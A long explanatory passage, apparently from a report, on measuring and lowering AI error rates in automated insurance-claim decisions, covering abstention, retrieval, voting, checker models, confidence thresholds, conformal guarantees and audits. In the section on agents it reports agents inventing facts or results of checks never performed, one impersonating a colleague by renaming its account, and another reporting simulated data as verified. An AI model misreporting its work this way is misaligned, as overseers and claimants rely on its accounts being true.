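This reply is correct, but a model that abstained on every question would satisfy it. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) therefore examines how many questions a system could answer if every answer had to be right. On this view, the two positions are compatible, because a model forced to answer everything will inevitably make some errors, and letting it abstain replaces errors with unanswered questions.

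In the consistency experiment, current models declined to answer 30% to 49% of the questions, yet 13% to 37% of the answers they did give were wrong. Most of these errors occurred when a model judged two wrong answers to be consistent.

The insurer should lose much less by having its model abstain, because the model is right on 98% of claims. If the model could recognise its own errors perfectly, it would need to abstain on only 2,000 claims a year. Because it can't, it would also have to abstain on many claims it would have got right, and the insurer would have to pay people to handle those too.

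### Requests that lack the needed information

A claim for an operation may arrive without the referral letter that shows why the patient needed surgery. No model can work out what the missing letter said, but a more capable one can be better at detecting that it is missing and requesting it.

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how well ten small open models recognise when a question can't be answered. The study used three sets of questions, some answerable and some not. One set contained questions with no definite answer, another paired questions with passages that didn't answer them, and the third removed a document needed for one step of the reasoning. The third set is closest to an incomplete claim file.

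Before a model produced its first token, the researchers compared its strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin an abstention, such as "Don't know". In 97.6% of cases, this comparison correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, with a range from 11% to 41%.

The models' internal calculations partly distinguished answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In randomly chosen pairs with one of each, the tendency to answer was stronger for the answerable question 81% of the time on average. The researchers traced this tendency through each model and found that the parts favouring an answer acted early, while the parts favouring abstention acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. A small separate program that read the activity of these parts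 made the choice between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more accurate.

These results suggest that developers could reduce this kind of error without giving models more knowledge. The ten models are small by current standards, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, but the improvement also appeared in models with 27 to 35 billion. Nguyen and colleagues cite larger evaluations in which leading models also failed to abstain reliably, and neither greater size nor longer reasoning consistently solved the problem.

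The insurer can test this by removing a necessary document from some claims it has already decided. The correct response is then to request the document, and any recommendation to pay or deny counts as an error.

### Sensitivity to wording

Changing the wording of an instruction can affect the error rate more than switching to a new model does. In the SimpleQA comparison, Kalai and colleagues also told both OpenAI models that only correct answers would earn credit and asked them to make their best guess. GPT-5-mini's share of wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%, while its share of right answers rose only from 16.0% to 21.8%. It correctly answered only about one in ten of the questions it had declined before. The same instruction had little effect on o4-mini, which was already answering nearly every question.

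GPT-5-mini was following its instructions, so a better model would not remove this error. A more capable model may even follow a badly worded instruction more closely. If the insurer's prompt told the model to "always give a recommendation", that instruction could override the caution the developer had trained into the model.

Progress does seem to reduce errors caused by differences in wording that leave the meaning unchanged. The newest models in the Princeton study generally handled rephrased requests somewhat better than older ones. This source of error may not be permanent, but the insurer should still test its own prompt in several wordings.

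A better model also can't settle what an ambiguous policy clause means. If a policy covers "necessary dental treatment after an accident" without defining "necessary", the insurer has to decide what the word means.

### Conditions that change after testing

Suppose the insurer raises its limit on physiotherapy from 12 sessions a year to 20 in January, but nobody updates the model's instructions. The model will wrongly deny every claim for sessions 13 to 20. A more capable model would also apply the old limit, and the error rate measured in December would not reflect these errors.

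There is little direct evidence on how much such changes add to error rates. The closest measured case is probably OpenAI's replay of past conversations, where differences between the test and the live service seemed to cause most of the largest forecasting errors. Those differences existed at a single point in time, so they are only weak evidence of what happens as conditions change over time.

Services around the model can also cause errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, searched the logs of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which several agents work together. In 26 runs, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the coordinating agent and ended the run. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

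The logs don't show whether the filter had changed since anyone tested the system. But a provider can change its filter at any time, and an organisation that tested its system before such a change would not know that its software issues an answer when the filter rejects a request. The fix is to make the software report a failure instead, which does not depend on the quality of the model.

### How agents carry errors forward

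An agent that takes many steps has more chances to notice a mistake, because later results may contradict it, but the mistake also has more time to spread. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

To see how common such patterns are, the researchers traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, most of them on question-answering tasks. For each run, they looked for the earliest mistake that led to the failure and any later evidence against it, and examined how the agents responded to that evidence.

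The mistakes usually came early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run in the 88 runs from the main collection. The most common kind, in 40 of the 95 runs, was a wrong decision made with adequate information. In another 25, an agent invented something, such as a fact or the result of a check it had never performed.

In 68 runs, or 72%, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7 of them. In 60 (88%), they either never mentioned it (41 runs) or acknowledged it and carried on (19 runs). In one of these 60, an agent checking the distances to some gyms noted that they were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

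Even when an agent or tool detected a problem, the response didn't fix it. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the false assumption behind it, so the same problem returned. Restoring a saved state from just before the mistake would have fixed only 35 runs. In most of the others, the plan or the instructions were at fault, so the agents would have repeated the mistake.

Anthropic's language model Claude did all this annotation, and the researchers have no measure of how often a person would agree with it. But they compared its results with existing human labels, which mark the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. Claude placed the start of the mistake within one step of the human label in 59% of the 88 runs. The two labels mark slightly different things, so perfect agreement was never likely, but this is modest support for the exact figures. The finding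 about content filters is firmer because it came from a plain text search.

The 88% figure doesn't measure how often agents ignore evidence in general, because the researchers studied only failed runs. A run in which an agent noticed contrary evidence and corrected itself would often have succeeded, and so been excluded. Some of the failed runs did contain earlier mistakes that the agents had repaired before a different mistake caused the failure.

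The runs also come from collections published in 2025, so newer models may make better use of the available evidence. To find out, researchers would need to trace mistakes through successful runs as well, and compare older and newer models on the same tasks. An insurer that uses agents could check its own records to see how often a later document contradicted an early assumption, and whether the agent then changed its recommendation.

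## Lowering the error rate by system design

The insurer can reduce errors without waiting for a better model. The supplier mostly controls tuning, but the insurer controls which documents the model receives and what happens to its output.

### Supplying source documents

The insurer can put the patient's file in the prompt, so that the model doesn't have to guess facts such as when cover began. If there are too many documents for the prompt, a program can search for the relevant passages and add only those. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The program usually converts the request and each stored passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and picks the passages whose embeddings are closest to the request's.

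Legal research tools are a well-documented example. LexisNexis advertised its tool, Lexis+ AI, as delivering "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested such claims in *Hallucination-Free?* with over 200 preregistered legal questions. They graded the answers by hand and counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about one question in six and answered 65% accurately. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on a third of the questions and answered 42% accurately. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI but answered only about 20% accurately, because over 60% of its answers were incomplete.

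The three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. But the researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. A similar instruction more than tripled GPT-5-mini's wrong answers in the SimpleQA comparison, so the test may overstate the benefit of retrieval. Many of the questions also concerned overruled decisions or conflicts between courts, but hallucination rates remained high on general questions such as those from bar exams.

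Retrieval can find the wrong document. A court decision may closely match the wording of a question but come from another jurisdiction, or a higher court may have overruled it. The model can also misread the right document. Westlaw's tool attributed a defendant's action to the court in one answer, and in several others it stated the opposite of what the court had decided.

Newer measurements are mixed. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Ouyang and Hariri, 2026) tested AI tools on statutory surveys, which compile the law on a question across many jurisdictions. Westlaw's tool was 58% accurate and LexisNexis's 64%, both worse than a standard retrieval system. *VLAIR* (Vals AI, 2025) compared ChatGPT, three specialist products and a group of lawyers on 200 US legal research questions. The four AI products scored within four points of each other, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark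 Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Alexi, which sells one of the products, reports that its product was 80% accurate and the lawyers 71%.

These tests used different questions, so they don't show a trend. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. The paper also cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. More lawyers probably use these tools now, so the count alone can't show whether the error rate has changed.

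A builder who wants better answers from retrieval should probably improve the search first. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026) tested combinations of components on 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, and the choice of embedding model affected the results most. The insurer could test its search on past claims by checking how often it finds the clause that decided the claim. It should also filter by insurance plan and treatment date before comparing meanings, because last year's policy will read almost exactly like this year's.

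### Checks by ordinary software

A conventional program can check anything the insurer can write down as an exact rule. It can add up an invoice, count the physiotherapy sessions a patient has used, or look up whether cover was active on the day of treatment. If the model's recommendation relies on a different result, the program rejects it. Often the insurer can run the program first, so that the model only has to use the result.

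The gain depends on the share of errors the rules cover. Suppose 150 of the model's 500 wrongful denials come from wrong totals, session counts or dates. A check that caught all 150 would leave 350, still above the limit of 300. The check also needs maintenance, because if it still applies an old physiotherapy limit, it will reject correct recommendations to pay.

Software can also look up every citation in a database, which would have exposed the nonexistent works in the Deloitte report. But a real source may not support the claim it is cited for. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) calls invented cases "the simplest failure" and argues that a citation has to be checked for jurisdiction, date, current status and content. In the Stanford test by Magesh and colleagues, Westlaw's tool cited a real California case, *Doo v. Packwood*, but gave the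 opposite of its actual outcome. A program that only checked whether the case existed would have missed this error.

A badly designed check can hide an error. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software suppressed citations to overruled cases but kept the statements that relied on them, which made it harder to verify the claims most likely to be false. When a citation fails a check, the software should also block the claim that depends on it.

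Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, measured a looser check that needs no exact rules. A program gave each answer three scores from 0 to 1: how well repeated answers agreed (*A*), how little the answer changed when the program reworded the question (*P*), and what share of its content words appeared in the supplied documents (*C*). It blocked the answer if

1 − (*A* + *P* + *C*)/3 > 0.55

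The test had 50 questions, and the documents gave a clear answer to only 10 of them. GPT-4o gave unsupported answers to 30% of questions without the check and 18% with it. The check blocked none of the 10 answerable questions.

Most of the remaining failures occurred when two documents contradicted each other. GPT-4o still answered 7 of the 10 such questions, because it chose one document's answer, repeated it consistently and used words from that document. Even an answer with the lowest scores reported for these cases (0.67, 0.46 and 0.26) would have a combined score of 0.54 and pass.

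Telling GPT-4o to abstain when the evidence was insufficient worked better. It gave no unsupported answers, but it declined one of the 10 answerable questions. The test was small and the models were old, but the weakness with contradictory documents follows from the formula. An insurer with two conflicting doctors' notes in a file would need a check that looks for such conflicts.

### Repeated runs and voting

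Another way to reduce errors is to run the model several times and take the majority answer. This helps with claims that the model usually gets right, but it makes errors more likely on claims that the model usually gets wrong. If the model errs on 10% of runs for a particular claim, the majority of three independent runs will be wrong only 2.8% of the time, but if it errs on 60%, the majority will be wrong 65% of the time. Voting does nothing for a claim that the model always gets wrong. The METR data suggest that agents fail mostly on the same tasks each time, so repeating the same model may reduce errors only slightly.

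Using different models seems more promising. Suppose three models each err on 2% of claims. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong on the same claim is

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12%

The insurer's 2,000 errors a year would fall to about 120. The gain shrinks quickly if the models make some of the same errors, as this table shows for errors that all three models share.

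| Share of each model's errors common to all three | Majority wrong | Errors per 100,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12% | 120 |
| One tenth | 0.30% | 300 |
| Half | 1.03% | 1,030 |
| All | 2% | 2,000 |

If the three models share half their errors, paying for all three roughly halves the insurer's errors. An insurer that assumed the errors were independent would have expected about a ninth as many as it got.

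Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In the 1980s, some proposed having separate teams write the same program, then using the answer that most versions gave. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that determines whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They ran each version on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

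The versions were individually very good. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the cases. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the versions failed independently. On two cases, eight versions failed at once. Some programmers had made the same mistake, such as comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. The version by the programmer with the most real-time experience also shared faults with others.

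Knight and Leveson concluded only that a calculation based on independence will overstate the reliability of voting, not that voting is useless. Supporters of the method criticised the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers complained of inaccurate statements about their work and stressed that they had tested only the assumption of independence.

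Language models also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, which covered 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, which covered 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often when both were wrong. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after controlling for company and architecture. An organisation that picks the three best models may therefore find that their errors overlap more than it expects.

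Some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others, which the random baseline ignores. The cause makes little difference to a vote, since a wrong majority gives a wrong result either way. A more important limitation for the insurer is that these agreement rates cover only questions that both models got wrong. When the only options are "pay" and "deny", two wrong models always agree, so the insurer needs to know how often both are wrong on the same claim.

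*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) directly tested majority voting among 15 models. The vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote often failed to select it. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

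The comparison somewhat understates the benefit of voting, because the 15 models included weaker ones and a user may not know in advance which model is best. Even so, 15 independent models that were each right only 70% of the time would produce a correct majority on 95% of questions. Shared errors probably explain much of the shortfall.

The insurer can measure how much the models' errors overlap before paying for a vote. If it ran three candidate models with 2% error rates on the same 10,000 claims, it would expect at least two to be wrong on the same claim about 12 times if their errors were independent, and about 103 times if they shared half their errors.

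### Splitting a task into small steps

For a long task, the builder can split the work into small steps and correct errors at each one before they spread. Voting on the final result does little if almost every run contains a mistake. An agent that errs on one step in 1,000 has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly and practically no chance of completing a million.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

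The researchers' system, MAKER, called a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, separately for every move. Each call supplied the strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new positions. MAKER collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers agree (the worst case), then requiring a lead of *k* votes selects the right answer with probability

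*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*)

At 99.9% accuracy per answer, requiring a lead of three votes would give about a 99.9% chance of completing every move correctly, compared with about 35% for a lead of two. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even very long tasks need few extra votes per step.

MAKER solved the puzzle without an error. It also used two simple software checks to discard answers that were too long or in the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Long answers were too rare to affect the average much, but discarding them reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Before this filtering, there were many more such moves than the one or two expected if errors were independent. Even with the filters, one move took 18 rounds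 of voting.

The number of moves in each step is crucial. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will get 100 moves in a row right on 37% of attempts, but 1,000 in a row on only about one attempt in 23,000. Collecting enough correct answers to win a vote on sequences that long would be extremely expensive.

The puzzle is unusually well suited to this method. The researchers supplied a strategy that works, the positions of the disks contain almost everything needed to choose the next move, and a program can compare two answers exactly. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that conventional code could solve the puzzle. Their result shows that models can carry out a known procedure very reliably, but not that they can find the right procedure. In preliminary work, the researchers also had models split up a task themselves, with promising results on multiplying large numbers.

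Some of the insurer's work has a similar structure. Suppose a claim requires ten separate findings, such as the treatment date and the number of sessions already used, and the model gets each one right 99.8% of the time. It will make at least one error on about 2% of claims, which matches its current error rate. If checks caught and corrected 90% of the errors in each finding, that rate would fall to about 0.2%.

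That calculation assumes the errors are spread evenly. Most of them might come from one difficult question that the insurer can't divide into steps with exact answers, such as whether a treatment was medically necessary. Splitting can also lose information. If one call processes the referral letter and another processes the invoice, the system may not detect that the two documents name different procedures unless the insurer adds a step to compare them.

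### One model checking another

Where no exact rule applies, a second model can review the first one's work. It may catch careless mistakes, but it will tend to approve errors that it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues found this when they used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. Each grading model overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. It also underestimated better models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own answer was wrong.

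For example, suppose a judge gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong and a weaker model gets 200 wrong. Both are wrong on 90 questions, and they give the same wrong answer to 60 of those. The judge marks these 60 answers as correct, along with the 790 that both models get right, so it gives the weaker model a score of 850 instead of 800.

A checker can also reject too many correct answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a detailed account of how an answer was reached makes a checker more likely to accept a wrong one. Five models reviewed restaurant recommendations that had to meet several criteria, such as price and service. Each of the 19 tasks had a correct recommendation and one that violated a single criterion, and the models could always see a customer review that revealed the violation.

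The researchers presented some recommendations with no accompanying account, some with a four-step summary, and others with a detailed walkthrough that included a claim that every criterion had been checked. The most elaborate version added a claim that one specific criterion had been re-examined, which was false when the recommendation violated that criterion. The researchers also varied whether each customer review was labelled with the restaurant it described. They ran each combination three times and analysed 4,551 judgements.

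The checkers were not fooled. They rejected at least 99% of the flawed recommendations whatever the account claimed, and nearly always named the criterion that was violated. But when the reviews had no labels, they also rejected 39% of the correct recommendations that came without an account, and 60% of those with the most elaborate one. The effect varied widely between models:

| Checker | Correct work rejected, no account | With the most elaborate account | Same account, reviews labelled |
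|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 30% |

The other two checkers changed much less. False rejections rose from 22% to 30% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 26% to 37% for Claude Opus 4.7, and neither trend was statistically significant.

Without labels, the stated reason for about 60% of the false rejections was that the checker could not tell which restaurant a review described. Labels eliminated this reason, but the three models in the table still rejected more correct work as the accounts became more elaborate. In about half of the remaining false rejections, the checker treated a criterion as violated because no review confirmed it. For most of the others, the reason given was genuine contrary evidence, such as a bad review of the correct restaurant, so some of those rejections may be defensible.

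The worst checker, Qwen3-Next-80B, was about as confident in its false rejections as in its correct acceptances, so its confidence did not help identify the false rejections. Its reported confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

False rejections matter far more at the insurer than in this test, because the insurer's model is right on 98,000 claims a year and wrong on 2,000, while half of the test's recommendations were flawed. At the test's average rates without labels, a checker would catch nearly all 2,000 errors, but it would also reject about 38,000 correct recommendations if they came with no account, or 59,000 if they came with an elaborate one. Rerunning these claims or passing them to staff would use up much of the saving from automation.

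Chen and colleagues calculate that, with their even mix of correct and flawed work, adding a detailed account is worthwhile only if a missed error costs about 15 times as much as a false rejection. If only 2% of claims contained errors and the rates stayed the same, a missed error would have to cost over 700 times as much.

The near-perfect detection is also unlikely to carry over to insurance claims, because the researchers planted each error and displayed the evidence against it. A wrongful denial may depend on a missing letter or a clause that both models misread. The insurer would get a better estimate by testing the checker on real errors from its first model, mixed with correct recommendations in realistic proportions. It can run that test with and without the first model's explanation, and label every extract with the claim, patient and document it came from.

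## Choosing which cases go to a person

If the model's error rate is too high for it to decide every claim, the insurer can use selective automation, where the model decides some claims and staff decide the rest. In the simplest form, the model gives each recommendation a confidence score. Ordinary software issues the recommendation if the score is above a threshold and otherwise passes the claim to a claims handler. A developer can also train a model to abstain by penalising wrong answers, but a threshold lets the insurer control how cautious the system is.

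### The trade-off between coverage and error

Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides without a person. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and, if the confidence scores are informative, also lowers the error rate among the automated cases.

Suppose the insurer sends staff the 20,000 claims with the lowest confidence scores, out of 100,000, and these contain 1,400 of the model's 2,000 errors. The 80,000 automated claims contain the other 600, so the error rate among automated claims falls from 2% to 0.75%. If the insurer had picked the 20,000 claims at random, they would have contained only about 400 errors, and the error rate among the rest would still be about 2%.

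Reviewers may not correct every error sent to them. If they corrected all 1,400, 600 errors would remain overall, but if they corrected half, 1,300 would remain.

A supplier can make the error rate among automated cases look good by automating very little. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) therefore reports four figures together, given here for the insurer: the share of cases cleared automatically (80%), the accuracy on those cases (99.25%), the share of errors caught for review (70%), and the share missed (30%).

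### Why discrimination matters more than calibration

How well a threshold selects claims for review depends only on how the confidence scores rank them. If the model halved every score, the scores would be badly calibrated, but the insurer could halve the threshold and send exactly the same claims to staff.

A well-calibrated model can still offer a poor trade-off between avoiding errors and keeping right answers. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated one that was wrong on 25% of questions. Its discrimination, the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, was 0.71. Cutting the error rate to 5% meant withholding 52% of its right answers. With discrimination of 0.85, the loss was about 28%, and it became negligible only at 0.95 or above. Published discrimination scores for realistic factual questions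 mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85.

The table shows how discrimination would affect the insurer if staff always received the 20,000 claims with the lowest confidence scores. It assumes that the scores for right and wrong recommendations follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width.

| Discrimination | Errors sent to staff | Errors left among automated claims | Error rate among automated claims |
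|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 400 | 1,600 | 2.0% |
| 0.60 | 620 | 1,380 | 1.7% |
| 0.71 | 940 | 1,060 | 1.3% |
| 0.84 | 1,400 | 600 | 0.75% |
| 0.95 | 1,850 | 150 | 0.2% |

The insurer's example therefore assumes discrimination of about 0.84, near the top of the published range.

### Where confidence scores come from

The easiest method is to ask the model how confident it is, preferably after it has answered. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared confidence stated before and after answering. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics questions, discrimination (how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones) rose from 0.50, or chance level, before answering to 0.79 after. The gain was modest for factual recall.

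Another method is to run the model several times and measure how often its answers agree. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods and a combination of them on three mid-sized open models. The combined score is the average of the share of runs that gave the most common answer and the mean confidence stated in those runs. If two runs both recommend denial, with 90% and 80% confidence, the score is (1 + 0.85)/2, or 0.925. If the two runs disagree, the share drops to 0.5.

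The table shows discrimination in mathematics and in the fields closest to insurance.

| Field | Stated confidence, one run | Agreement, eight runs | Combined, two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Business | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Health | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Law | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

On average, two runs with the combined score worked better than eight runs with either method alone. Law was an exception, and even eight combined runs reached only 0.68. Results may be better in mathematics because developers concentrate on it when they train reasoning models. A health insurance claim involves both medical facts and contract wording, so the insurer shouldn't assume its results will be as good as those in mathematics.

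The insurer could also train a second model to predict whether the first model's answers are right. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, did this with Qwen3-14B, an open model. They trained a copy of the model on 8,000 of its answers to trivia questions, each marked right or wrong. For comparison, they asked the original model whether each answer was true and used the probability it gave to "True".

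Across two confidence thresholds, the trained predictor raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among the released answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. When the researchers applied it to a different set of questions without retraining it, it still did better than the original model's own judgement, but under a scoring rule that penalised errors it did worse than releasing no answers. The insurer has plenty of past claims for training such a predictor, but would need to retest it for each new plan.

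A predictor can read the model's reasoning as well as its answer. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) found that reading the whole reasoning record improved discrimination, but that the predictors with the best discrimination tended not to have the best calibration. For a simple threshold, the insurer should prefer the predictor with better discrimination.

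### Similar accuracy, different amounts of review

Two systems with the same accuracy can need very different amounts of staff time. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits. The researchers, most of them at the company Scale AI, gave each system a patient's record and a question, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The system had to answer yes, no or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and state its confidence.

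The researchers used half the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each system and the other half to test that threshold. They assumed that people would correctly resolve 90% of the cases sent to them. A system qualified if the lower 95% confidence bound on the combined accuracy of the system and human review was at least 76%.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
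| Discrimination | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Cases sent to a person | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated accuracy with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |

GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review than Claude Sonnet 5, although their accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. The researchers chose this pair because the two had similar accuracy but different discrimination, so the gap illustrates the point but isn't typical. Across all 16 systems, though, accuracy and discrimination were almost unrelated (correlation −0.12).

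Better discrimination didn't always mean less review at this target. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the best discrimination, at 0.71, but needed review of 61.9% of cases, while the equally accurate MiniMax-M3 needed 33.9%. This is because a system may output only a few different confidence figures, so moving the threshold past one of them can send a large block of cases to review. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five figures, and the only threshold that met the researchers' selection rule sent every case to a person.

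GLM-5.2 sent only 10.9% of cases to review and reached an estimated accuracy of 76.2%, but it failed to qualify because the lower bound of that estimate was 72.5%, too low to be adequate evidence of its accuracy.

The 90% figure for human reviewers is the weakest part of the study, since nobody reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues calculated how far it could fall before each system failed to qualify. GPT-5.4 needed reviewers who were right on at least 80.5% of the cases they received, and Claude Sonnet 5 needed at least 67.7%.

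The 76% target is also far too low for most high-stakes decisions. The published figures imply that about 22% of the verdicts GPT-5.4 issued without review were wrong, as were about 16% of Claude Sonnet 5's. Even on the half of cases where each system was most confident, accuracy ranged from 74.5% to 83.7%. With the target raised to 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of cases to a person, partly because the combined accuracy of system and reviewers could not exceed the 90% assumed for reviewers.

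### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods use cases with known answers to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee. Suppose the insurer wants at most 1% of automated claims to be wrong. It has experts determine the correct answers for 10,000 recent claims and runs the model on them. For each possible threshold, it counts the automated claims and the errors among them, then calculates an upper bound on the error rate. It picks the threshold that automates the most claims with an upper bound of 1% or less. A threshold that automated 8,000 of the claims with 60 errors would meet this limit, because the measured error rate would be 0.75% and the 95% upper bound about 0.93%.

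According to *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026), this kind of method guarantees, with a chosen probability such as 95%, that the error rate among future automated cases will stay within the limit. The guarantee doesn't depend on good confidence scores, but if the scores are poor, the method automates fewer cases, or none.

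Other conformal methods return a set of possible answers that contains the right one with, say, 90% probability. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) points out that such sets are less useful when a system must give one answer or abstain. The 90% is also an average over all cases, including those sent to a person. Suppose the method returned "pay or deny" for 20% of claims and a single answer for the rest. The sets with both answers couldn't be wrong, so the errors, up to 10% of all claims, would all fall among the other 80%. Up to 12.5% of the automated decisions could be wrong.

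Both kinds of guarantee assume the cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the test cases together with future ones would make no statistical difference. A change in the mix of claims breaks this assumption. Salem and colleagues tested three small open models on multiple-choice questions and found that a moderate change in the mix caused the standard method to exceed its error limit in up to 47% of trials.

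Even without such a change, the guarantee covers only the average error rate. If 200 of the insurer's 600 remaining errors fell among 4,000 cancer claims, the error rate for those claims would be 5%, even though the overall rate was 0.75%. Salem and colleagues address this by setting separate thresholds for groups of cases. On one of their two sets of questions, this eliminated the observed violations for two of the three models, but the share of questions the models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On the harder set, the models sometimes answered no questions under this method.

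The guarantee can fail even if the cases stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, calibrated eight small models, then changed the temperature or the precision of the models' stored numbers. In one test, sets meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time did so 90.2% of the time when the settings matched, but only 63.9% on average when the settings differed, and 50.8% in the worst case. The effect was mild in some other tests. A supplier might reduce precision to save memory, so the insurer should ask for notice of such changes and then recalibrate.

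An insurer usually wants to promise two things at once, such as automating at least 80% of claims and getting at most 1% of those wrong. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that certifies that both promises hold after the mix of cases changes, or refuses if the evidence is too weak. The practical version certified only 8 of 1,024 simulated settings, all correctly, and it refused when the researchers moved from one set of reading questions to another.

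This refusal is more useful than a guarantee that no longer holds. But the method still assumes that only the mix of cases has changed, not the chance of error on any given case. If the insurer raised its physiotherapy limit without updating the model, that assumption would fail too.

### Confident errors and random audits

A confidence threshold cannot catch errors the model makes with high confidence. A model working from an outdated physiotherapy limit might report high confidence in every wrongful denial. Checking whether several runs agree wouldn't help. Raising the threshold may not help either, since Gemini models in the clinical audits reported 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases.

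Staff corrections won't reveal these errors, because staff see only the claims the model was unsure about. The insurer therefore needs an audit in which experts decide a random sample of the automated claims without seeing the model's recommendations. The sample has to include claims at every level of confidence.

If the insurer audited 1,000 of its 80,000 automated claims, it would expect to find seven or eight of the 600 errors. The audit would correct only about 1% of the errors, so it would mainly be useful for estimating the error rate and finding patterns in them. The estimate would be rough, since eight errors in 1,000 claims would be consistent with a true rate from about 0.35% to 1.6%.

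The insurer can learn more about the worst errors by auditing denials more heavily. Suppose the automated claims include 8,000 denials, of which 150 are wrong. A sample of 1,000 automated claims would contain about two wrongful denials, while a sample of 1,000 automated denials would contain about 19. The insurer would have to weight the results to estimate the overall error rate, because denials would be overrepresented.

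The size of the audit also determines how quickly the insurer finds a shared fault. Suppose one misread clause causes half of the 150 wrongful denials, or about 1.5 a week among 160 automated denials. If the insurer suspends denials under a clause after finding five errors with the same cause, it would do so after about six months if it audits 20 denials a week, and after about five weeks if it audits 100. But an insurer that audits 100 of every 160 denials could review all 160 before sending the letters.

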